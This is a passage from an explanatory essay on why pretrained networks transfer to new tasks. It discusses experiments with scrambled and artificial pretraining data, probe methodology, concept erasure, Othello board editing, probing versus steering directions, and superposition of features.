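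Colour is arguably a concept too, and shuffled pixels keep their colours. Perhaps for this reason, Neyshabur and colleagues also shuffled the red, green and blue values separately, which leaves only the distribution of brightness values. The larger problem is that they measured speed by average accuracy on the training images over 100 passes through the data. A network can do well on this measure by memorising the images, so faster training does not necessarily mean better answers on new ones.

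They also fine-tuned from copies of the network saved at different points in pretraining. The gain in speed levelled off with the tenth copy, but accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about the sixtieth. So the general benefit to training appears early, while whatever improves accuracy on similar images takes much longer to learn.

A result from Neyshabur and colleagues is harder to assign to either side. They fine-tuned two networks from the same pretrained weights and found that averaging the final weights, in any proportion, gave a network that also worked well. Averaging failed for two networks trained from scratch, even when both started from the same random weights. This suggests that pretraining puts a network in a broad region of good solutions and that fine-tuning keeps it there. But the two fine-tuned networks also had very similar features, so staying in that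 region and reusing features may amount to the same thing.

### What fine-tuning can build

Liu and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning improves on frozen features. On a dataset of car models, an output model on frozen ImageNet features misclassified 24.2% of the test images, compared with 14.0% for a fine-tuned network. On bird species, fine-tuning reduced the error from 35.1% to 21.0%, while on a set of office objects the error was 0.45% with either method. Both methods fitted the training images almost perfectly, so the frozen features had enough information to separate those images, but fine-tuning produced features that worked better on new ones. The frozen features were already useful, since they classified about three quarters of the cars correctly.

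The clearest case of building comes from language. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained two copies of RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. One copy was trained on ordinary English and the other on the same sentences with the words in random order. They then fine-tuned both on normal text for tasks such as judging sentiment or deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

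The copy that had read scrambled sentences was only 3.3 points less accurate on average than the normal copy. Networks without pretraining were about 21 points below the normal copy, so scrambled text gave about 85% of the benefit of pretraining. The share was similar even on a task designed to depend on word order, judging whether two sentences made of nearly the same words mean the same thing. The normal copy scored 94.5%, the scrambled one 89.7%, and a network without pretraining 56.6%.

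The scrambled copy had not worked out English grammar during pretraining. When Sinha and colleagues asked it, without further training, to choose between a singular and a plural verb, it chose correctly 59% of the time, compared with 91% for the normal copy and 50% for guessing. It learned to use word order during fine-tuning. When they scrambled the fine-tuning examples too, accuracy dropped on most of the tasks.

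A network can therefore transfer well to tasks that involve grammar without having learned much grammar beforehand. This counts against the view that grammatical concepts explain the success of these models. It counts much less against the general claim that transfer depends on shared concepts, because a scrambled sentence still shows which words occur together. "Refund", "furious" and "cancel" appear in the same complaints regardless of word order, and a network could learn topics and sentiment from that alone.

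A third copy tests this reply. It was trained on a text of the same length made by drawing words at random according to how common they are, so related words no longer tended to appear together. This copy was about 18 points worse than the normal one and gained only about 13% of the full benefit, even though it had trained for just as many steps. If the main benefit of pretraining were better-scaled weights, this copy would probably have done much better, although training on noise may also leave the weights less well scaled than training on text.

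With its layers frozen, the model trained on scrambled text still lacked some grammatical information. Sinha and colleagues trained probes on the final layer of this model and of one trained on normal text. The probes told past from present tense with 88% accuracy in both models, but they detected whether two neighbouring words had been swapped with 58% accuracy in the scrambled-text model and 82% in the normal one.

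### Sentence encoders that nobody trained

Frozen features can also do well when the layers that produce them have never been trained. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) passed pretrained word embeddings through networks with random weights and trained only a linear classifier on the output. They compared these random encoders with two well-known trained ones: InferSent, which learned from a large set of labelled sentence pairs, and SkipThought, which took about a month to train.

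Over ten tasks, the best random encoder was on average 1.7 points worse than InferSent and 0.4 points better than SkipThought, though the second comparison is a little unfair to SkipThought, which used older word embeddings. Random processing also improved on the word embeddings alone. In classifying questions by type, averaging the 300-dimensional embeddings gave 81.5% accuracy, while randomly projecting them into 4,096 dimensions before pooling gave 88.8%. Mapping overlapping points non-linearly into a larger space makes them more likely to be separable by a flat boundary.

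This result counts against the idea that transfer needs concepts *in the intermediate layers*, but transfer may still need concepts elsewhere in the model. Wieting and Kiela attribute most of the performance to the word embeddings, which were trained on large amounts of text. Word embeddings also accounted for most of the ambition probe's accuracy on Llama 3 8B. For tasks that depend mostly on which words occur, an untrained network may only need to preserve the information in the embeddings.

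### Nonsense text, music and brackets

To rule out knowledge of words as the source of transfer, researchers have pretrained networks on data that contain no human language. In *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021) invented 5,000 three-letter words, such as "aab", and strung them together at random to make documents. They wrote programs that summarised these documents by simple rules, such as copying every sentence that contains a certain keyword. They pretrained a small transformer on 100,000 pairs of documents and summaries, then fine-tuned it to summarise real documents and scored its summaries by how many words they shared with a reference summary.

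On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the network scored 9.9 without pretraining, 35.2 after pretraining on nonsense and 39.4 after ordinary pretraining, so pretraining on nonsense gave 86% of the benefit of ordinary pretraining. On reports of basketball games, it gave slightly more benefit than ordinary pretraining. But on two datasets with much shorter summaries, one of news and one of film reviews, it gave only 36% and 38% of the benefit.

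Most of the benefit on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles seems to come from learning to copy. One pretraining task was to put shuffled nonsense sentences back in order. A network trained to write out the reordered sentences later scored 28.6 on the news articles, while one trained to give only the order as numbers scored 7.2, which is worse than no pretraining. Krishna and colleagues also tested an older kind of network with a built-in copying mechanism, which scored 29.7 without pretraining and only 0.1 higher with nonsense pretraining.

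This also means that the 86% is partly due to a weak starting point. Without any pretraining, the older network closed two thirds of the gap between the transformer's from-scratch score and the fully pretrained score. A transformer trained on 10,000 articles apparently fails to learn copying, so anything that teaches it to copy will seem to provide most of the benefit of pretraining.

Copying does less to explain the results on the basketball reports. In another pretraining task, the network was given the first half of a nonsense document and had to write the second half. The words were random, so the first half could not help it predict the second. Yet the network later scored 33.7 on the basketball reports, compared with 4.0 for training from scratch and 37.5 for ordinary pretraining. It may have learned to write at length and use full stops, which would help with reports that are typically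 456 tokens long, or its weights may have become easier to train. Neither would involve learning a concept in any useful sense. However, the same pretraining did not help with the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles.

In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) tested whether structure learned outside natural language still helps a network predict language after that structure is frozen. They trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time, on piano music, Java code or artificial brackets. Then they froze everything except the word embeddings and trained those on Spanish, so no token kept its meaning from the first stage. Finally, they measured how well the network predicted Spanish text.

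They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss. A perplexity of 100 means that the network predicts as well, on average, as a uniform guess among 100 words. The last column gives the share of the benefit recovered, calculated from the loss, with random words as 0% and Spanish as 100%.

| First trained on | Perplexity on Spanish | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Random words with Spanish frequencies | 493 | 0% |
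| Piano music | 256 | 29% |
| Nested brackets | 171 | 47% |
| Brackets that may cross | 170 | 47% |
| Java code | 139 | 56% |
| English | 85 | 78% |
| Spanish | 52 | 100% |

Brackets alone gave half of the benefit, which is a lot for frozen layers. The result for crossing brackets is especially striking because that text differs from the random text only in that its tokens come in pairs. However, the pairs did carry some information about Spanish, because Papadimitriou and Jurafsky copied the distances between partners from those between grammatically linked words in Spanish sentences. Every human language they tried, including Japanese and Turkish, also did better than code, music or brackets, so something that human languages share and these other data lack must account for the difference.

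In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) tested whether briefly training a transformer on brackets reduces the training it then needs on English. A network with a billion weights reached a certain loss after training on 1.63 billion tokens of web text. When training began with about 30 million tokens of crossing brackets, such as `([{])}`, the network reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. By their calculation, each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text. The reduction may be much smaller for today's large models, which train on trillions of tokens.

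The benefit depended on the data the network was trained on first. In experiments with a smaller network, training first on strings of random numbers made the later loss worse than no prior training. Repeating strings, like 123123, didn't reduce the loss either. Training on extra web text for the same number of steps helped less than training on brackets, though too much bracket training was harmful.

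Hu and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible. After the bracket stage, they identified the half of the attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention block) that mattered most for predicting brackets. After the network was trained on English, they disabled the other half. The network did better on English, and on a test of grammar, than when they kept a random half of the heads or only the heads that had not mattered for brackets. It was therefore still using attention heads it had developed for brackets, which we would not expect if the bracket stage had only given it well-scaled weights.

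### Whether nesting counts as a shared concept

A defender of shared concepts can cite the bracket experiments as support. In "the customers who called on Monday were angry", the verb "were" belongs with "customers", several words earlier, much as a closing bracket belongs with its opening one. People can label a token as "not yet matched with its partner". If that property counts as a concept, brackets and English share at least one concept, and the attention heads show the network reusing it.

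This reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim much weaker than it first appeared. The original argument was about concepts related to a text's meaning, such as urgency or deadlines. If pairing counts as a concept, copying probably does too, and the claim becomes untestable again unless its defenders name the concept beforehand.

Hu and colleagues predicted that the most helpful artificial languages would contain nesting or similar dependencies and be simple enough for a transformer to learn reliably, even for strings longer than those it trained on. Crossing brackets of many kinds meet both conditions and helped most. But strictly nested brackets of many kinds, which meet only the first condition, helped more than brackets of a single kind, which meet both. The conditions seem to matter, but they don't fully explain the results.

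None of these experiments tests a bracket-trained network on as few examples as the engineer's 200 complaints. Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned on 10,000 news articles. The LSTMs had frozen layers, but they learned their Spanish word embeddings from a corpus of 100 million tokens, and the transformers trained on brackets were then trained on about a billion tokens of English. Pairing and copying can make a language easier to learn from plenty of text, but a network trained only on brackets would have to learn what "refund" means from the complaints themselves. The argument from few examples is still strong in that case.

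## The case that a probe shows readable information and not a concept the model uses

Both sides of the argument so far have relied on probes. Defenders of shared concepts cite high probe scores as evidence that a network already had what a new task needs, while Sinha and colleagues used low scores to argue that a network had not learned some grammar. The third view is that probe scores can't settle such questions, because a probe's success may depend more on the text or the probe's own training than on whether the network uses the concept.

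### No layer can add information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an attempt to measure mutual information. Let T be a label, such as a word's part of speech, S the sentence and R the activations. The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits it takes to state the label, and H(T | R) is the number still needed by someone who knows the activations. The mutual information is the difference:

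I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The network computes R from S and nothing else, so the activations can't reveal more about the label than the sentence does:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

For example, if half of a set of film reviews are favourable, stating a review's label takes 1 bit. Some reviews are ambiguous, so perhaps even an ideal reader of the text would need another 0.2 bits on average to determine the label. The text then provides 0.8 bits about the label, and no layer of any network can provide more.

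A layer's activations usually contain as much information about a sentence's sentiment as the sentence itself. If no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle recover each sentence from its activations, so no information is lost. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, though they ignore the limited precision of numbers in a computer. The assumption holds about as well for networks with random weights as for trained ones. So whether the activations contain information about sentiment depends almost entirely on whether the text does.

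Networks differ in how easy the information is to read. If someone encrypts the reviews with a strong cipher, anyone with the key can recover every word, so no information about sentiment is lost. But a linear probe trained on the encrypted reviews would do no better than guessing. Alain and Bengio concluded that training can do the opposite and make information easier to read.

Real probes are not ideal readers, so a probe's average loss (in bits) gives only a lower bound:

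I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − loss

Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, even if it is complex, because it gives the tightest bound on how much information the activations carry about a property. They tested this on part-of-speech tags in eleven languages with BERT, the model RoBERTa was based on. In English, specifying a word's tag took 3.61 bits on average. Given BERT's activations, 0.23 bits of uncertainty remained, compared with 0.39 given fastText, which assigns each word one vector regardless of context. Most of the information the probe read from BERT was therefore available from the word alone. In six of the eleven languages, the estimated information was no higher for BERT than for fastText. BERT's activations also identify the word, so an ideal probe would find at least as much information in them as in fastText's vectors. The shortfall shows how far a probe trained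 on limited data can be from an ideal one.

The inequality is correct but matters less for transfer than it might seem. Mutual information measures how much activations reveal about labels to someone who already knows how the two are related, whereas the engineer with 200 complaints has to learn that relationship from the complaints. A network can make the relationship much easier to learn without adding any information. Pimentel and colleagues themselves conclude that researchers should try to measure how easy a property is to extract.

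### Subtracting what the probe can memorise

One way to test what a probe shows is to check how well the same probe learns labels that the network can't have learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo, an older language model with two layers that read a sentence in both directions. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, with each tag as common as in the real data. A word kept its tag in every sentence, so "love" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word.

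On ELMo's first layer, the selectivity (real minus random accuracy) of a linear probe and of a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units was

linear: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0
one hidden layer: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the second's 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo because that probe could learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Hewitt and Liang raised its selectivity to 16.6 by cutting the hidden layer to 10 units, which lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, but it didn't help.

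Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe predict both real and random tags.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that memorise badly. Knowing a language involves a good deal of memorising, and they see no reason to penalise probes for it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem with a prompt-based probe, which scored 74.48% on random tags. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, though another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption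 that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. Activations that clearly distinguish words make any word-by-word labelling easier to learn.

The control also has to test for the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of written reasoning would work when patched into another run of the model. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could score well by using only the position. One control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. On average, their AUROC (the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) was higher by 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

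The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the property. That is reasonable if "encode" means that a probe can read the property more easily than an arbitrary one, but high selectivity doesn't show that the network uses the property.

### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure effort directly. Imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who doesn't, while both have the activations. How many bits must the sender transmit? In the version they call online coding, the sender transmits the first block of labels without any help from a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat.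 With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block, the total is

L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label)

where p(label) is the probability that the latest probe gives to the correct label, and the sum runs over all examples after the first block.

For the 200 complaints, the first 50 labels take 1 bit each. If a probe trained on those 50 always gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, the next 50 labels take 0.32 bits each, or 16 bits in all. If a probe trained on the first 100 always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the last 100 labels take 15 bits in all. The total is 81 bits, compared with 200 without a probe. A probe that became accurate only after training on 150 complaints would require a much longer message, even if its final accuracy were the same.

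On ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov's probe scored 97.5% on real part-of-speech tags and 91.9% on random ones. Sending the real tags took 96 kilobits and sending the random ones took 515, a far clearer difference. On the embeddings below that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%). A word's embedding is the same in every sentence, so it identifies the word perfectly but can't show whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. The random tags still took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones.

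Another version also counts the length of the probe's own description, so training tends to remove units the probe doesn't need. Each probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. After training on activations from the language model's first layer, the probe for the real tags kept 55 and 35 units, while the probe for the random tags kept 272 and 260. So the real tags follow a simpler rule, in addition to taking fewer examples to learn.

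### Probing a network that learned nothing

Researchers also run the same probe on an untrained network, and now apply a similar check to sparse autoencoders. Alain and Bengio, using an untrained image network, and Wieting and Kiela, using random sentence encoders, showed that random processing can help a classifier. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings and randomized all the weights above them. The table gives accuracy and, after the slash, codelength in kilobits, measured by online coding.

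| Property | Embeddings | Untrained first layer | Trained first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% / 462 | 95.7% / 294 | 97.8% / 192 |
| Grammatical relation | 80.9% / 175 | 90.3% / 106 | 94.0% / 74 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9% / 1,149 | 77.6% / 1,081 | 86.4% / 570 |
| Role in the event | 81.1% / 381 | 84.4% / 365 | 91.9% / 212 |
| Same person or thing | 89.9% / 60 | 90.7% / 65 | 92.9% / 51 |

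An untrained layer mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours, and for some properties this mixing provides most of what a probe needs. The untrained layer gave 62% of the trained layer's saving in bits over the embeddings for part of speech and 68% for grammatical relations, but only 12% for the type of phrase. A probe reached 95.7% accuracy on part of speech using a network that had learned nothing beyond its word embeddings, so accuracy that high does not by itself show that ELMo's layers learned part of speech in training.

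These shares depend on how the bits are counted, though. When the message includes a description of the probe, the untrained layer's share for phrase type is 53% rather than 12%. Voita and Titov stress that their two ways of counting bits agree, and the trained first layer does come out ahead under both on every property they tested. But the two methods produce very different estimates of how much of the benefit comes from training.

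### Properties that the training task did not need

These checks don't test whether the network relies on a property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built networks for which they knew a property was useless.

Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the answer, and others on an equal number of ordinary pairs. The researchers then froze the networks and probed them for tense. In one design, probes scored 82.9% on the network trained on ordinary pairs and 82.8% on the one trained only on the past tense, compared with 50% for guessing. They repeated this with four designs and for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and the object. Making the property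 useless for the task never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points.

Memorised verbs can't explain this result, because the words that reveal the property in the probe's training examples did not appear in its test examples. The pretrained word embeddings that the networks started from explain much of it. When Ravichander and colleagues used random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense in that design fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. In artificial tasks, they found that networks encoded a property well above chance even when it occurred in the data as random noise.

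The sentences were sorted by tense using simple rules that agreed with the standard tense labels about 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably slipped through. The networks were also older and smaller than transformers, and they learned one narrow task. A language model predicts every next word, and almost any property of a text occasionally helps with that, so it is harder to name a property that a language model has no use for.

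The result shows that a probe can read information that the network doesn't need for its task. It is more encouraging for transfer, because a network that retains tense while learning a task that doesn't use it still has tense available for a later task that does. But the probe's score doesn't prove that either task depends on tense.

### Erasing a concept

Defenders of concepts can reply by removing a concept from the activations. If the model relies on it, the model's behaviour should change.

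The basic operation is simple. Train a linear probe, take its row of weights w, and subtract the part of each activation that lies along w:

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

Removing a probe's direction from the activations makes its weighted sum zero for every input, so that probe becomes useless, but another probe with different weights may still work. Ravfogel and colleagues developed a method that trains a new probe on the edited activations, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing.

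Probes are hard to interpret when concepts occur together. Suppose complaints vary in urgency, u, and anger, a, each either 1 or −1, and most urgent complaints are angry. Suppose also that a frozen network stores u and a in separate units.

| Complaint | Share | u | a | a − 0.6u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent and angry | 40% | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Urgent and calm | 10% | 1 | −1 | −1.6 |
| Not urgent but angry | 10% | −1 | 1 | 1.6 |
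| Not urgent and calm | 40% | −1 | −1 | −0.4 |

Removing the unit for urgency doesn't remove all the information about urgency, because a probe on the remaining unit, which encodes anger, would still predict urgency correctly 80% of the time. If the experimenter removes that unit as well, the information about both urgency and anger is gone, and any change in the model's behaviour might be due to either loss.

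Belrose and colleagues found a way to remove, in a single calculation, only the information that linear probes can use. In this example, it would leave the number in the last column. That number averages zero for both urgent and non-urgent complaints, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing about urgency from it. The sign of the number still shows whether a complaint is angry, but for most angry complaints the signal falls from 1 to 0.4, so later layers that use anger may behave differently. A later layer with a non-linear step could also still recover urgency exactly, because the four kinds of complaint still have four different numbers.

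A change in behaviour after erasure shows that the model used something the edit removed, but this may be only a feature correlated with the concept. Removing the same number of random directions as a control shows how much damage any such edit does. If behaviour stays the same after erasure, the model may not need the concept, or it may read the concept non-linearly or recompute it in a later layer from tokens that the edit didn't change.

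In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test which properties, such as part of speech, BERT needs for predicting words. They removed each property and measured the effect on BERT's predictions. The size of this effect did not correlate with how well an ordinary probe could read the property beforehand. Erasure gives defenders a way to show that a model uses a concept, but these results also support the sceptics, because a high probe score did not show that BERT needed the property.

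### Editing the board in Othello

Adding false information can reveal more than removing true information. The best-known example uses a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict the next move in records of Othello games. In Othello, players place discs on a grid and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. The network received only lists of moves, given as the names of squares, without the rules or a picture of the board.

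Probes could read the contents of each square from the activations. To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's reading of a chosen square changed, for example from a black disc to a white one. Changing a disc in Othello changes which moves are legal, and the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that were legal on the edited board. This shift occurred even for boards that no real game could produce, where the network can't have been repeating positions from its training data.

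Li and colleagues needed non-linear probes to change the predicted moves. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues made the same kind of change by adding or subtracting the directions of linear probes for "my disc" and "your disc".

This is much stronger evidence of use than a probe score. Random damage, or a change to something only loosely related to the concept, might make the predictions worse but would be very unlikely to turn them into the correct set of moves for a different board. Othello suits this test unusually well because its rules determine exactly what should follow from each edit. Nobody has a comparable rule for which words should follow if a complaint were slightly more urgent and otherwise the same. The experiments also don't test whether the model would use its board representation for a new task.

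### The best direction for reading is not the best for steering

Language models lack such exact rules, so researchers often test a concept by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations and measuring how the output changes. Many take the direction from a probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this is a good choice in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They mainly studied truthfulness, using true and false answers to 817 questions, and sentiment, using 2,000 Yelp reviews.

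There are two obvious candidates for a concept's direction. The mean difference, Δμ, is the average activation of the examples that have the concept minus the average of those that don't. A good probe also takes account of how widely the examples of each kind are spread, which the covariance matrix Σ describes. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions between the two:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, rescaled to length 1

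Here I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction suited to probing, and a very large one gives the mean difference.

An example with two units shows why they differ. Suppose the concept raises both units by 1 on average, but the first has a variance of 1 within each kind of example and the second a variance of 9. With λ = 0, the probe weights the first unit nine times as heavily because the second is noisy. With λ = 5, the average of the two variances, the ratio is about 2.3, and with a huge λ the weights are equal. Ignoring a noisy unit is sensible for detecting the concept, but imitating the concept's effect on the network probably requires moving both units.

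A strong enough push in any direction will change the output, so Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at steering strengths that produced the same side effect. They measured the side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering on 200 unrelated sentences. (The divergence is zero if steering changes nothing.) For each model and concept, they chose a small divergence, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats, and recorded every direction's steering effect at that value. For truthfulness, the effect was how much the true answer gained in log-probability over the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

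In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probing directions did. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect. The result was most extreme in Gemma, where the mean difference for truthfulness hardly worked as a probe (AUROC 0.596) but steered the model much better than the best probe did.

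Repeating the comparison at ten depths in each model gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, with six directions in each. The best direction for steering lay further towards the mean difference in 59 of the 60 combinations, although in four of those the two ranges of near-best directions partly overlapped. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where adding the mean difference did not make true answers more likely.

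The results for sentiment were less clear. In the main experiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two did 27–56% better than the mean difference. But the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same short texts for both, the advantage of the in-between direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The best direction for probing still differed from the best direction for steering.

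The models may still use truthfulness or sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker predicted where steering would work best in all six cases by assuming that only the part of the push along the mean difference matters. We would expect this if the models respond to the concept and the probe's direction is tilted away from it to avoid noise. The mistake is to treat the probe's weights as the concept's direction. The study also covers only single directions, and it measures changes in probabilities, so a direction that scores well may not change the model's answer.

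Another experiment, by Sadeghi and Becker, shows how easily steering can mislead. They steered the models towards "I don't know" on factual questions. The share of "I don't know" answers rose by 18–44 percentage points, depending on the model, when the model was uncertain, meaning that it rarely repeated its wrong answer. When it repeated the wrong answer consistently, the share rose by only 2–5 points. But a random direction with the same side effect also raised the share by 1–9 points on the uncertain questions. Some models encode an answer that they fail to state, but the experiment gives no evidence that steering found this missing knowledge. Where a correct answer had appeared among the model's other attempts, steering corrected 3–11% of the wrong answers, and a random direction corrected 6–9%.

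### Carrying directions from one model to another

Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether a direction found in one model works in another. Activations in different models have different lengths and no common order, so they first fitted a linear map on neutral text:

h(B) ≈ M h(A) + b

The steering experiments applied the map M to a direction d from model A and used the result, M d, to steer model B. Applying A's probe to B requires a map from B to A, so a second map translated B's activations into A's terms before the probe was applied. Neither map was fitted to any text labelled for truthfulness or sentiment.

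Testing two concepts on each of the six ordered pairs of three models gave twelve comparisons. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect of the target model's own mean difference. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the mean difference kept a smaller share than the probe did. However, nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

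The comparison also favours the probes somewhat, because an AUROC close to 1 changes little even when a probe gets noticeably worse. The transferred probes kept 65–79% of the gap between their scores for the two kinds of example, and by that measure they beat steering in nine of the twelve comparisons, rather than the eleven found with AUROC. The maps fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts much less well than neutral text, which may account for part of the loss in steering. With only three models, anything peculiar to Gemma, such as its poor mean differences, affects eight of the twelve comparisons.

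## Whether single concepts can be isolated in the activations

The dispute over transfer would be much easier to settle if every concept had its own unit or direction in the activations. Researchers could find the direction for urgency, confirm that it responds to nothing else, and check whether a model that sorts complaints relies on it. But neither probes nor the theory of shared tasks guarantees that such a direction exists, and networks can mix concepts because they lack the room to represent each one separately.

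### Three features in two dimensions

Llama 3 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers at each layer, but texts can be about far more than 4,096 things. A network can store more features than a layer has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers per token to record whether a complaint mentions refunds, parcels or passwords. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for refunds, (−0.5, 0.87) for parcels and (−0.5, −0.87) for passwords. The activation is the sum of the directions for the topics present. To read a topic, a later layer multiplies the activation by that topic's direction, number by number, and adds the results.

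| Topics mentioned | Activation | Refund reading | Parcel reading | Password reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refunds | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Parcels | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Refunds and parcels | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a complaint mentions one topic, a non-linear step that sets negative readings to zero removes the interference completely. When it mentions two, the readings for those topics are still positive but half as large. When it mentions three, the directions cancel out, and the activation is the same as for a complaint that mentions none of them.

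The scheme therefore works if the topics rarely occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of complaints, only about 1% of the complaints that mention at least one topic mention two or more. More dimensions also help. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/64, so one active feature barely affects the reading of another. Even 64 unrelated features active at once would typically cause an error of about 0.13.

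However, superposition makes single units hard to interpret. In the example, the first number falls below zero for both parcels and passwords, which are unrelated. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, and a unit that responds to only one feature monosemantic.

### Three assumptions about features

The idea that a network's features are directions combines three assumptions:

1. Each feature is one-dimensional, so a single number gives its value.
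2. Each feature is linearly readable from the activation.
3. The features add up to the whole activation, when each direction is multiplied by its feature's value.

In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent the days of the week as a circle, which is a counterexample to the claim that every concept is one-dimensional. If the seven days are evenly spaced, moving two days ahead is a turn of about 103 degrees, whatever the starting day. No single direction preserves this circular order. With Monday at the top of the circle, for example, Tuesday and Sunday are at the same height. A linear probe can still pick out each day, because a straight line can separate any one of the seven points from the other six. Interventions on the circle changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, so the models seem to use it.

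The assumption that an activation is the sum of its feature directions, each scaled by its reading, can fail even when every feature is one-dimensional and linearly readable. Suppose a layer stores urgency and anger in separate units, and a later group of connected units detects ultimatums by reading both equally. An urgent and angry complaint has the activation (1, 1), and its reading along the ultimatum direction, (0.71, 0.71), is 1.41. Adding the urgency direction, the anger direction and 1.41 times the ultimatum direction gives (2, 2), twice the actual activation.

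If a circuit responds to a direction for ultimatums, that direction belongs on a list of the network's features, even if it is a blend of the directions for urgency and anger. Choosing which directions to list becomes harder as the number of features grows. A model might describe a thousand products by fifty properties, such as weight and price, with some circuits storing facts about toasters and others responding to anything heavy. A list of product directions makes the toaster circuit look simple but gives the weight circuit a thousand small connections. The weight circuit looks simple with a list of property directions, but the toaster circuit then looks complicated. A method that looks for a single list of directions that add up to the activation may therefore miss features the network uses, even if they are all directions.

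### The search for single neurons

Researchers first looked for concepts in single units. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found one unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. Fixing that unit's value changed the tone of the text the network generated.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched more systematically, probing seven language models for over 100 features, including verb tense, programming language and people's occupations. Each probe could use at most k neurons, where a neuron is one of the numbers in a feed-forward block just after its non-linear function. That function acts on each number separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to correspond to features. The residual stream has no such step, so there is no reason for its features to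 correspond to single numbers.

A probe with k = 1 can use only one neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that seemed to respond only to one property of the text, such as being Python code. In early layers, the models represented phrases such as "social security" with several neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases. Larger models represented features with fewer neurons on average, though many features did not change as models grew. Some gained a neuron of their own, and some split into finer features.

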